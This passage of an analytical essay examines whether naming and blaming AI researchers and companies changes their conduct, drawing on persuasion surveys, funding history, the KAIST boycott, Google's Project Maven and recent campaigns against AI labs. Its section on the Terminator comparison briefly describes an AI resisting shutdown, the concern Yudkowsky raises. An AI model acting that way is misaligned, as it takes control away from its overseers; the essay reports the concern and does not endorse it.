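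A commenter pointed out that this measured whether people liked a text, not whether it convinced them to take the risk seriously. Steinhardt's series spends little time on AI risk, so an article on another subject might have won. The texts also differed in author, length and style, and people may have disliked Carlsmith's for its philosophy as much as for its subject.

Gates has better evidence on persuasion, from interviews with 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI. When Gates followed up five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. There was no comparison group, and a lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean agreement. Even so, there is no evidence that any of the public accusations had a result this good.

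Krueger's experience suggests that annoyance can at least start such conversations. He says he was, as far as he knows, the second person to go into AI largely out of worry about human extinction. Soon after he arrived in Montreal in 2013, a fellow student asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, and Krueger said it would probably "eat the earth". Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. After the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014) and the press simplified its argument, practically every AI researcher was annoyed by what they took to be ignorant speculation. Krueger thinks they discussed the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. The argument on his group's mailing list ran to 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio.

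Krueger kept arguing for a decade while colleagues mocked him, then initiated the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023. Bengio was one of its two lead signatories, according to Obsolete, a newsletter and podcast. Bengio attributes his change of mind to something other than Krueger's persistence.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that he read a draft of computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the danger and understood the argument, but still felt good about his work because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. Within months of ChatGPT's release, he had cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed the letter asking for a pause. He found it painful to accept that his life's work might be destructive, and told TIME that it was like acting well all your life and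 then hearing that you had been "building a bomb". He thinks that people in this position tend to brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments.

If he is right, accusing researchers adds to the discomfort that makes them look away. But leaving out the accusation wasn't enough in his case, since he changed course because of a working chatbot, not Russell's book. The earlier arguments may have helped him understand the chatbot's significance, but there is no way to test this.

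All this evidence is about the claim of extinction, so we can learn hardly anything from it about naming. Gates and Burns didn't compare versions of a text with and without a company's name, and neither survey included a question about naming. To settle the 2022 argument over Yudkowsky's wording, someone would have to give half of a group of researchers the page with "Facebook AI Research" and the other half the same page with "another AI lab", then compare how many in each half kept reading and how many changed their minds.

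### Whether AI risk is like *The Terminator*

People who warn about AI usually dislike comparisons to the Terminator films. The journalist Kelsey Piper called it ridiculous to imagine robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity", and Yudkowsky has complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum, replied that they had misremembered the films, because Skynet doesn't hate anybody. In the first film it decides that all people are a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators panic and try to switch it off. Yudkowsky fears much the same thing, that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

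skluug therefore thought it dishonest to say that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, and bad tactics too. If you deny the likeness and then describe machines exterminating humanity, your listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood you or whether you are hiding something.

Several readers pointed to other ways the films mislead. The films put the danger in humanoid robots, when it comes from the intelligence itself, and they let people win gunfights against machines that would really leave them no chance. One reader thought that engineers and policy staff, who have little time and pride themselves on being practical, would stop listening as soon as a film was mentioned, and might also assume the speaker got the idea from one. skluug later conceded that the charge of dishonesty was too idealistic. Another reader said that, in their experience, most people easily set the time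 travel aside, and the comparison made the danger feel real to them.

The Skynet comparison is roughly right about why an AI might turn on people but badly wrong about what would follow. Its usefulness depends on the audience. Raising it with researchers achieves little, since they can already picture a machine that resists being switched off. Dropping it won't win over Goertzel or Dietterich, though, because neither was objecting to the film.

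### What moves the public

Blunt warnings of extinction also do poorly with voters, whom campaigners may hope to reach if they give up on researchers. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

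Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and can't relate the end of the world to their own lives, but admit that they haven't tested these explanations for AI. Their method also only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that the extinction messages had no effect, or that the top-ranked messages would get anyone to sign a real petition. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to say that AI might kill everyone. But the result fits the survey of researchers, who also tended to worry about more immediate risks.

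Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs, children and relationships, and using the public's anger to win rules that also guard against catastrophe, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. This would suit a campaign that names companies, because a parent can blame a particular chatbot for harming a child, while extinction is still a risk rather than a harm someone has caused. Soares would probably find it suspicious for someone who expects extinction to talk mainly about jobs. The danger Trippenbach and colleagues see is that politicians might respond only with parental controls.

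## How funding bodies respond to "don't build Skynet"

Ben Goertzel read the accusations against him and went on building AGI. A funder could have stopped him without changing his mind, because researchers who lose their salaries and computers usually have to find other work. So a warning that only annoys researchers could still reduce risk if it alarms the people who pay them.

Some researchers feared that warnings about AI would keep them from getting funding. In a 2011 LessWrong discussion, one member quoted Eray Ozkural's complaint to supporters of the Singularity Institute that "your people are making AGI code look like a nuclear warhead", or something worse, since it could go off on its own. Ozkural asked whether they were trying to stop researchers like him from getting any funding. The member replied that this did seem to be part of the plan. The member thought the institute was one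 of many organizations that wanted to be present at the birth of superintelligence, and that these groups would spread more fear about each other as it came closer.

Nobody in the discussion cited a lost grant. The same member noted that it was hard to raise money for AGI a decade or so before it was likely to pay off, so Ozkural might have struggled even without any warnings. The institute had also helped to pay for Goertzel's OpenCog, which would be odd if it wanted to cut off funding for AGI projects.

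How governments have responded to frightening research is better documented. They have stopped funding it, disowned the frightening part and funded the rest, funded research on making it safe, and used its problems as a reason to spend more.

### Stopping the money for dangerous virus experiments

In 2012 two groups of scientists made headlines by altering the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A year-long moratorium on H5N1 research followed, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped releasing new money for any project that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air.

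The pause took effect immediately, and officials didn't have to persuade any virologists first. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, called it "really excellent news".

It is less clear that naming the flu studies caused the pause. The headlines came in 2012, and the government kept funding this kind of work for another two years. When officials paused the funding, they cited "recent U.S. biosafety incidents", a series of accidents at the government's own laboratories. The earlier publicity probably helped them decide which experiments to worry about, but it took the accidents to make them withhold money. The pause covered a type of experiment and named no laboratory, so no scientist could complain of being singled out.

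The pause had large gaps. Officials could withhold new grants, but they could only "encourage" scientists with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. American officials had even less control over research in other countries, and Popular Science's *U.S. To Stop Funding Superviruses, For Now* pointed out that a Dutch team had developed one of the best-known dangerous strains. The government expected to have a permanent policy within a year, but it didn't lift the pause until December 2017.

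An agency that wanted to do the same for AI would have trouble writing the rule. The virus officials could list three viruses and describe the changes that worried them. Nobody has found a comparable line between dangerous AI research and ordinary statistics, as the LessWrong author who wanted to warn funding agencies conceded in 2012. Frontier developers also don't depend on research grants, so an agency could only ask them to stop, as the government did with privately funded virologists.

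### Disowning "grey goo"

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything by putting molecules in the right place. He thought they could end pollution and open up the solar system, but warned that assemblers able to copy themselves would pose "basic threats to people and to life on Earth". This fear became known as "grey goo", after the feared mass of runaway machines. By 2002 it had reached the public through an essay in Wired by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and a novel by Michael Crichton.

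Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, was campaigning for a federal nanotechnology program at the time. Baum (2003) reports in *Nanotechnology*, which introduces an exchange of letters between Smalley and Drexler, that Smalley believed talk of danger threatened public support for the field. In 2001 Smalley had called self-copying robots a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" and urged the government to go ahead with its program. He argued that such robots were impossible because the "fingers" needed to place single atoms would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and said that Smalley apparently feared for the funding of current research.

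Smalley and Drexler never settled their dispute over the chemistry. In his last letter, Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He described speaking to about 700 school students near Houston, who had written essays about nanotechnology beforehand. Nearly half of the essays he read assumed self-copying robots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried.

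The U.S. House version of the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* included a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's name for his proposal, was technically feasible. If it was, the experts would estimate how soon it might arrive and recommend a research agenda. The final law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), required a study only of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, pointed out that scientists had already achieved that.

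The journal also reported who was behind the change. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies in the field, had admitted that the group approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. The group's president, Mark Modzelewski, denied any plot. In his version, neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions", according to the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*. (Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute.)

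The scare didn't reduce the field's funding. Federal spending on nanotechnology rose from $270 million in 2000 to $961 million in 2004, while Joy and Crichton were frightening people about it. The new law authorized about $3.7 billion more for five agencies over the four years from 2005. But The New Atlantis reported some years later that none of the federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council recommended in 2006.

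Fear of nanotechnology did lead to some research on its dangers. The law called for a study of responsible development, covering self-copying machines and their release into nature. It also required the program to consider nanotechnology's social effects, including its possible use in building AI "which exceeds human capacity". Physics Today's *Scholars Probe Nanotechnology's Promise and Its Potential Problems* suggested that one motive for such work was to "head off a publicity fiasco".

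Smalley may have been right that assemblers were impossible, in which case the government lost little by refusing to fund them. But it also gave up a study that might have confirmed this. Drexler had wanted vigorous research all along, because he thought a country that failed to develop the technology would be disarming itself. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), he complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate. He and a colleague now argued that manufacturers wouldn't need machines that copied themselves.

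Ozkural had reason to fear the same treatment. AGI research in 2011 was a small and slightly embarrassing branch of AI, so agencies could have refused to fund it while supporting everything else. But this would have done little for safety. Refusing to fund a frightening project reduces risk only if more respectable research doesn't lead to the same technology, and the frontier developers reached today's models through machine learning, a mainstream field that agencies could support without believing in AGI.

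### Paying for safety research

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, invited proposals for making AI systems safe. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered $20 million over two years, in grants of up to $1.5 million. Applicants had to state in plain English what "safe" meant for their system and test whether the system met that standard. NSF ruled out projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate.

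The call asked for ways to inspect a model's internal workings for unexpected behavior, and it listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures to prevent. This is close to what Yudkowsky fears, described in terms an engineer could accept. The call did not mention extinction or Skynet.

Public alarm was not the only reason for the program, because people who already worried about AI helped pay for it. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant, a quarter of the planned total. NSF's other partner was Good Ventures, which had led the 2012 investment in Vicarious.

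The first awards, announced later in 2023, totaled $10.9 million for 11 projects. NSF listed work on self-driving cars, robots and power grids, and a Harvard project on the short-term and long-term safety of systems like ChatGPT. NSF put more than $800 million into AI in the same financial year, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF funded 500 new AI programs in 2023 with more to come*, so these awards equaled a little over 1% of its AI spending. The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

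The British government has been more open about the danger. Its AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, first gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to protect hospitals, financial markets and other systems from AI-related failures (*Strengthening AI Resilience*). In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a larger fund for research on keeping AI under human control. The institute warns on the fund's website that without this research, future systems might operate "in ways we cannot fully understand or control". The fund's first round paid more than £27 million to over 60 projects.

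The UK government now officially accepts a good part of the warning that Goertzel called the "Scary Idea", but it doesn't conclude that anyone should stop building. When it announced the fund, it said that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", a lack of trust, and help Britain keep its competitive edge. The US government took a similar position. The White House had called for the same kind of funding a week earlier, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In 2026, however, the Treasury Secretary ruled out a pause because China wouldn't join it.

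The developers are now among the funders. Anthropic backed the Alignment Project from the start, and OpenAI added £5.6 million in February 2026, about a fifth of the total, as the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Their money may well pay for useful research. But a fund that relies on the developers would find it awkward to attack one of them publicly, and a company that critics name as reckless can point to its contribution in its defence.

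### When problems justify more spending

The British announcement treated a danger of AI as an obstacle to using more of it. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) found in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* that the US Department of Defense has used similar reasoning for years. They collected 7,187 of the department's calls for grant applications from 2007 to 2023, searched and sorted them with software, and then read a selection closely.

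A recurring pattern in funding calls has been called "one small problem". The funder praises a method, admits that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix that. In a 2021 call, for example, the funder praised the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, at games such as chess and Go, but doubted that this success would carry over to practical problems and asked researchers to find out. In a 2022 call, the funder admitted that machine learning was holding back autonomous military systems, and proposed research to make those systems trustworthy enough to use.

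However, the department did not always respond to a flaw by spending more. In 2017 and 2018, its officials complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, and several calls barred applicants from using it. Widder and colleagues found that this changed around 2020. Officials still admitted that tiny changes in conditions could easily defeat such systems, but they now described AI as inevitable. In one 2020 call, an official wasn't sure that AI would make a country powerful, but said that the world "finds itself in a race" to develop it anyway. Critics who point out a flaw in military AI may therefore delay its development by a few years, after which the department may fund research to fix that flaw.

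Widder and colleagues openly criticize military research, and they chose examples to illustrate the pattern but didn't count how often it occurs. They also studied calls for funding applications, which don't show who got the money. Most importantly, the officials were admitting technical faults, and they weren't responding in any of the quoted calls to a warning that AI might kill everyone. An official who believed that warning might react differently to a flaw that gets worse as the system becomes more capable.

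Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that describing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it and investors to fund it. The editorial offers no measurements, but the logic is sound as far as it goes. Someone who warns that a machine could take over the world is also saying that it would be extremely powerful, and a general may focus more on the power than on the warning.

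### Private money

Most of this evidence is about public agencies, but venture funds and other private investors now supply far more of the money for frontier AI. The Department of Defense requested $1.8 billion for AI research and development in 2024. Shapira valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars in 2026, nearly 400 times that request and NSF's $800 million combined, although a company's value is not what it spends in a year.

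Investors also have less reason than officials to be cautious. An official who funds a disaster gets the blame and earns nothing extra if the research succeeds, while an investor can lose only the money they put in and may multiply it many times if the company succeeds. Anthropic still sold shares in 2026 after warning investors of catastrophe. This is only one case, and investors may have read the warning as legal boilerplate, but it suggests that a general warning won't deter them.

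Agencies can therefore no longer cut off a frontier developer's funding as they might have cut off Ozkural's. If campaigners persuaded NSF to stop funding AI, universities would suffer most, including their safety teams, and the frontier developers would carry on. Agencies still influence the field in slower ways. They pay to train many researchers who later join companies, and they can develop safety methods that any company may copy. Carnegie Mellon University, one of the main centers of American AI research, gets 42% of its research funding from the Department of Defense, so a change in the department's priorities matters a great deal to many academics.

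### Who pays the critics

Groups that attack AI companies have no product to sell, so they rely on donors. Much of the philanthropic money for work on AI risk has come from Good Ventures on the advice of Open Philanthropy, so people in the field closely watch what these two will support.

In late 2024 a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team wrote an EA Forum post to correct what they saw as misconceptions about its funding. They wrote that frontier AI companies were creating "enormous risks to humanity" and that people too seldom criticized the companies' reckless behavior. They said that several groups Open Philanthropy supported regularly criticized the companies, and that some proposed laws almost all of the companies opposed. They also warned readers not to guess why a group had been turned down, since Open Philanthropy rejected most applicants, for many different reasons.

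Other forum users were not fully convinced. A colleague of the grant-maker collected examples of groups supported by Open Philanthropy criticizing AI companies, but two of the critics were journalists at a publication it had never funded. The grant-maker admitted the mistake and pointed instead to a similar tweet by someone Open Philanthropy had supported. Another commenter thought that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Dustin Moskovitz could put a group's funding at risk. The commenter considered this more important than Open Philanthropy's own tolerance of criticism, because Good Ventures supplied nearly all the money. The grant-maker disputed the size of that share, but agreed that Good Ventures had declined to fund some kinds of right-of-center advocacy.

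Nobody in the discussion cited a group that had lost a grant for naming a company, or a grant for a sustained pressure campaign against one. A funder who accepts a critical tweet might still object to a blockade. Most of the AI money went to training people and to basic research, and the grant-maker thought most concrete progress came from people working behind the scenes for years. But they did want those who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to say so "loudly and repeatedly". They added that some groups might prefer donors who have never had connections to AI companies, which seems wise for any group that plans to attack one.

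Critics of extinction warnings also complain that the warnings divert research money. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told VentureBeat in 2023 that research money is limited while worry is not, so money spent on extinction may not be available for work on the harm that AI already does. On this view, the warnings cost some researchers their funding but don't scare any funder away from AI.

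Thomas Dietterich, who had won one of the 2015 safety grants, told the same reporter to look at the financial incentives on both sides. Organizations such as MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute raise money by convincing donors that AI could end the world, while researchers like him raise it by convincing agencies and companies that better AI will improve science, medicine and national defense. Because of these incentives, a funder who hears only from applicants will get an exaggerated picture from one side or the other. But a financial motive doesn't make either claim false, and Dietterich didn't question anyone's sincerity.

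## Two military AI projects that were named: KAIST and Project Maven

Donors and government agencies can stop a project by refusing to fund it. In 2018, two groups without that power tried to change military AI projects in other ways. More than 50 researchers declared a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research center it had opened with an arms maker. About 4,000 Google employees objected to the company's part in Project Maven, a US military program that uses AI to analyze drone footage. Both groups were worried about weapons and war rather than extinction, but each named a single AI project and told its managers what to do, and enough time has passed to see what happened to the work.

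### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 KAIST and Hanwha Systems opened the Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence. Jun (2018), in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, reported that 25 KAIST researchers would work on four tasks: a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system, and software for tracking objects. Hanwha wanted all four finished by the end of the year. Jun described the partners as joining a global competition "to develop autonomous arms".

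Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, began asking KAIST about the center in early March and got no answer for about a month. On 4 April he published a letter whose signers included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) gives the full text. The signers said they would boycott "all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until its president assured them that the center would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". They would not visit KAIST, host visitors from it or contribute to its research projects.

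KAIST replied within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, said KAIST had no intention of developing "killer robots" and promised, in almost the same words as the letter, that it would do no research on autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. Walsh said this left "some questions unanswered", according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears* (2018), but the signers called off the boycott on 9 April.

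Walsh pointed out that KAIST had ignored his private request but answered the public one within a day. He had asked for much the same assurance both times, so this is unusually direct evidence that public pressure works. It can't show whether KAIST was responding to the publicity or to the threatened boycott, because Walsh introduced both at once. A reporter's inquiry may even have been enough, since Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018) says that KAIST made its denial after the magazine contacted it.

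The threat was well chosen, though, because a university of KAIST's standing wants foreign partners and visitors. Times Higher Education ranked it 95th in the world that year, and Walsh called it "the MIT of Korea". The signers could refuse to collaborate or visit without asking anyone's permission. They also worked at so many universities that KAIST couldn't easily have replaced them, which is why Meyer (2018), in *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University*, thought the boycott could have a real impact.

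Ronald Arkin, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, found it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory (Crowder, 2018). He had a point about fairness, but the boycott's breadth probably made it stronger. KAIST researchers who had nothing to do with weapons would also have lost their partners, which would have given them a reason to complain to the university's president.

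### What KAIST did afterwards

Shin denied that KAIST had meant to build such weapons, and if he was telling the truth, the boycott prevented nothing. Some of the evidence supports him. Jun's article had said that AI arms in general "would search for and eliminate targets without human control", and had given missiles, submarines and armed quadcopters as examples. The signers later quoted that statement as if it described what KAIST was developing, and Meyer listed the examples as the center's goals. Of those examples, only submarines appeared among the four tasks, and that task was navigation.

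The partners were partly responsible for this. *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* (Park, 2018) reports that they had issued a press release announcing that they were joining the competition to develop autonomous arms. Hanwha's chief executive had also spoken of combining AI with existing "weapons systems".

KAIST immediately took the news of the center's opening off its website and began calling Hanwha Systems an "IT firm". It also said that it would continue its work with Hanwha and its defense research. All four tasks could go ahead under the pledge, because a person can still decide whether a submarine that steers itself fires. There seems to be no public record of whether the center completed the tasks.

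By June, KAIST had set up an ethics subcommittee on AI, according to *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI* (Jun, 2018). It also invited Walsh to a public forum on AI ethics, where he spoke ten weeks after ending the boycott (UnBias, 2018). The invitation is some evidence against the view that an accused institution will stop listening to its critics.

Meanwhile, KAIST's military research continued and probably grew. In 2019, KAIST announced that it would host a seven-year Future Defense Artificial Intelligence Research Center, and that two of its professors had won a six-year, 3.6 billion won project on groups of unmanned machines. In 2020, Hanwha Systems signed a three-year research agreement with KAIST's graduate school of AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*. *Hanwha Aerospace, KAIST to jointly develop off-road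 self-driving techs* (Kim, 2023) reports that Hanwha Aerospace, a sister company, opened a laboratory at KAIST in 2023 to develop self-driving off-road military vehicles. In July 2025, KAIST joined an agreement with Hanwha Systems and others to develop AI for defense, starting with a model to help air defense forces understand what is happening on the battlefield.

None of these projects clearly breaks the pledge, but a violation would be hard to prove. The letter didn't define "meaningful human control," the signers had no right to inspect anything, and software that finds a route over a hillside works equally well in a supply truck and in an armed robot.

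The signers hadn't demanded that KAIST stop military research, and Walsh thought some of it was legitimate, such as robots that clear minefields. They got the assurance they asked for, which has some value because anyone who catches KAIST building a killer robot can now quote it. But there is no sign that the university dropped any project.

### What Google gave up

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. That September, Google signed an 18-month contract to supply software that labels objects in the footage. It held the contract through a Virginia firm, ECS Federal, and The Intercept (2018) described this arrangement as an attempt to conceal Google's role. Reporters revealed the deal in March 2018.

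Live Science's *Google Will End Its 'Evil' Partnership with the US Military* reported that several employees resigned and about 4,000 signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". According to Associated Press' *Reports* (2018), the employees demanded that Pichai cancel the project and adopt a policy against any use of Google's technology in warfare.

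Google at first told its staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Leaked documents then showed that executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2019). On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven" (ITPro Today's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash*). Google also published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

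The employees had won a great deal in about three months, though less than they had asked for. Google let the contract expire instead of canceling it. It renounced work on weapons but not other military work, and the following year its head of global affairs, Kent Walker, was still seeking military work in areas like cybersecurity and search and rescue.

### Who took over Maven

Walker told employees in 2019 that another technology company would take over Google's part of Maven and run some of it on ordinary Google cloud servers. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new company. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, the military also kept using Google's algorithms, which a different firm now maintained. This ended only when Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and stopped its work on Maven.

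Other large companies were more willing to work on Maven. In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson estimates from public records that Amazon and Microsoft received at least $50 million for work on the project. Their subcontracts don't mention Maven. ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft won $50m in military contracts after Google's Project Maven exit* explains that Poulson inferred the connection from other subcontracts under the same ECS Federal deals that do mention it. Kraus, drawing on Manson's reporting, also says the two companies took Google's place.

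Palantir, a data analysis company whose Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down, gained the most. It built the Maven Smart System, which combines the AI's detections with maps and other intelligence and lets a user choose a target and order a strike. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says Palantir stepped in shortly after Google withdrew. But Google had supplied image recognition, while Palantir mainly built the platform soldiers use to view the results, so Palantir might have won that work even if Google had stayed.

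By September 2026 the Maven Smart System had more than 100,000 users, twice as many as in January, according to Harper (2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's chief AI officer said the system had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, about 340 a day.

The protest may still have slowed Maven for a while. Kraus calls Google's departure a major setback, although Maven spread to more than 60 sites in the year of the protest. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul, a member of the Maven team wrote that they would have survived if Google's resistance hadn't delayed the use of AI on drone cameras. He can't know that, and more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. But if he is right about the delay, the employees had more effect on Maven than its later growth suggests,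 and some of that effect may have been harmful.

### The end of Google's pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue, a pledge it had written itself and could delete without anyone's consent. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, reported that a spokesperson, asked why, pointed to a blog post saying that "democracies should lead in AI development". In the new version, Google says only that it will try to align with international law and human rights, wording that NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls "almost meaningless".

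In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) compares what followed with the Maven protests of 2018. Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the total later reached about a thousand, a quarter as many as had opposed Maven. Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Under the contract, Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon.

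Private lobbying did not prevent the deal either. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to stop it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes lobbying senior managers in person, messaging the chief executive and proposing a framework that nobody evaluated. More people resigned over military work later in the year. One of them, the research engineer Sofia Liguori, told Biddle that she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people (*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026).

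A former employee who resigned over Maven gave Nolan several reasons why Google's staff have lost influence. Layoffs have made them easier to replace, and managers think AI may do some of the staff's work. Google also shut down the internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that they could have used to organize. Some employees hadn't heard of the new letter.

Refusing had also become riskier. In 2018 Google could give up a $9 million contract without any obvious penalty. When Anthropic rejected the same "any lawful purpose" language in 2026, the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defense contractors to stop using its products. Google's managers could see that they might be punished for refusing, so even a better organized staff might have lost.

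### Five points of comparison

| | KAIST, 2018 | Google and Maven, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who applied the pressure | More than 50 researchers, almost all from other universities | About 4,000 of the company's own employees |
| What they could withhold | Visits, invitations and joint research | Their labor |
| How exact the demand was | A promise about one kind of weapon, with its key term undefined | An end to one contract, and a broad policy against warfare |
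| Whether anyone could check compliance | They could check that KAIST made the promise, but hardly whether it kept it | Yes for the end of the contract, much less for the policy |
| Whether the work continued elsewhere | KAIST itself continued its military AI research | Other contractors took over, at first with Google's algorithms |

Campaigners would find most of these conditions harder to meet with a frontier developer today. A boycott by professors would have little effect on a company that employs its own researchers and owns its computers. Employees can still withhold work the company needs, but Google's experience suggests that they need large numbers, early information and a way to talk to each other. A customer may also be able to threaten the company with much greater losses than its employees can.

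Campaigners can still make exact demands. "Let this contract end in March" makes it hard for a company to pretend it has complied, and a campaign today could ask just as plainly for a right to veto particular uses of a model. But an exact demand is most useful when somebody can check whether the company has met it. Staff and reporters could tell that Google's Maven contract had ended. Once Gemini is running on a classified network, the people who built it can't see what the military does with it, as a DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan.

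The biggest obstacle is that other companies can take over the work when one refuses it. Google was one of eight companies covered by the Pentagon's classified-network agreements of May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Anthropic had briefly been in a stronger position, because its Claude models were the only large language models running in the Maven Smart System. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research, admitted that he couldn't simply switch on a replacement. He also said that the Pentagon would never again depend on a single model, so the next company to refuse will probably have less power to slow the work.

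A ban that covered every country and company would avoid this problem. Walsh had hoped that the KAIST boycott would add urgency to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which resumed on the day the boycott ended. Kraus notes that after more than a decade of such efforts, the countries involved still haven't agreed on a definition of "autonomy".

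## What followed when campaigners named the leading AI companies

The researchers who threatened to boycott KAIST and the Google employees who opposed Project Maven each objected to one project inside a much larger institution. In 2025 and 2026, campaigners made demands of the leading AI companies that ranged from publishing a missing safety document to ending all AI development. A company can write a document in a few weeks, but it would give up most of its business if it stopped developing AI. Companies therefore have more reason to refuse larger demands, though meeting them would usually do more for safety.

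### Requests for a missing document

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a report on how it had tested the model for dangerous abilities. It had promised the White House such reports in 2023 and made similar commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. Journalists and policy experts criticized Google by name. Google said the release was experimental, then published a short summary on 16 April and a fuller account on 28 April.

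PauseAI protested outside DeepMind's London office at the end of June. In August the group published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was keeping its commitments. The early criticism may have led Google to publish the two documents sooner, but the protest and the letter came after both, so they could only affect how Google handled its next models.

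xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a safety report. Boaz Barak, the OpenAI researcher who had disliked being compared to a Nazi, called the way xAI had handled safety "completely irresponsible". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. On 20 August it published a report that included some of those results. The complaint came from competitors' employees as well as activists, and xAI did not say whether it had made any difference. It doesn't seem to have changed the company's habits much, since the Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F a year later, partly for weak testing.

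These concessions required little of the companies, and neither made the model itself safer. A published test result is still useful, because outsiders can dispute it and compare it with the next one.

### Changing a policy or a contract

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which still controlled the company in December 2024, when executives proposed ending that control. In April 2025 more than 30 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and several former employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The company said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

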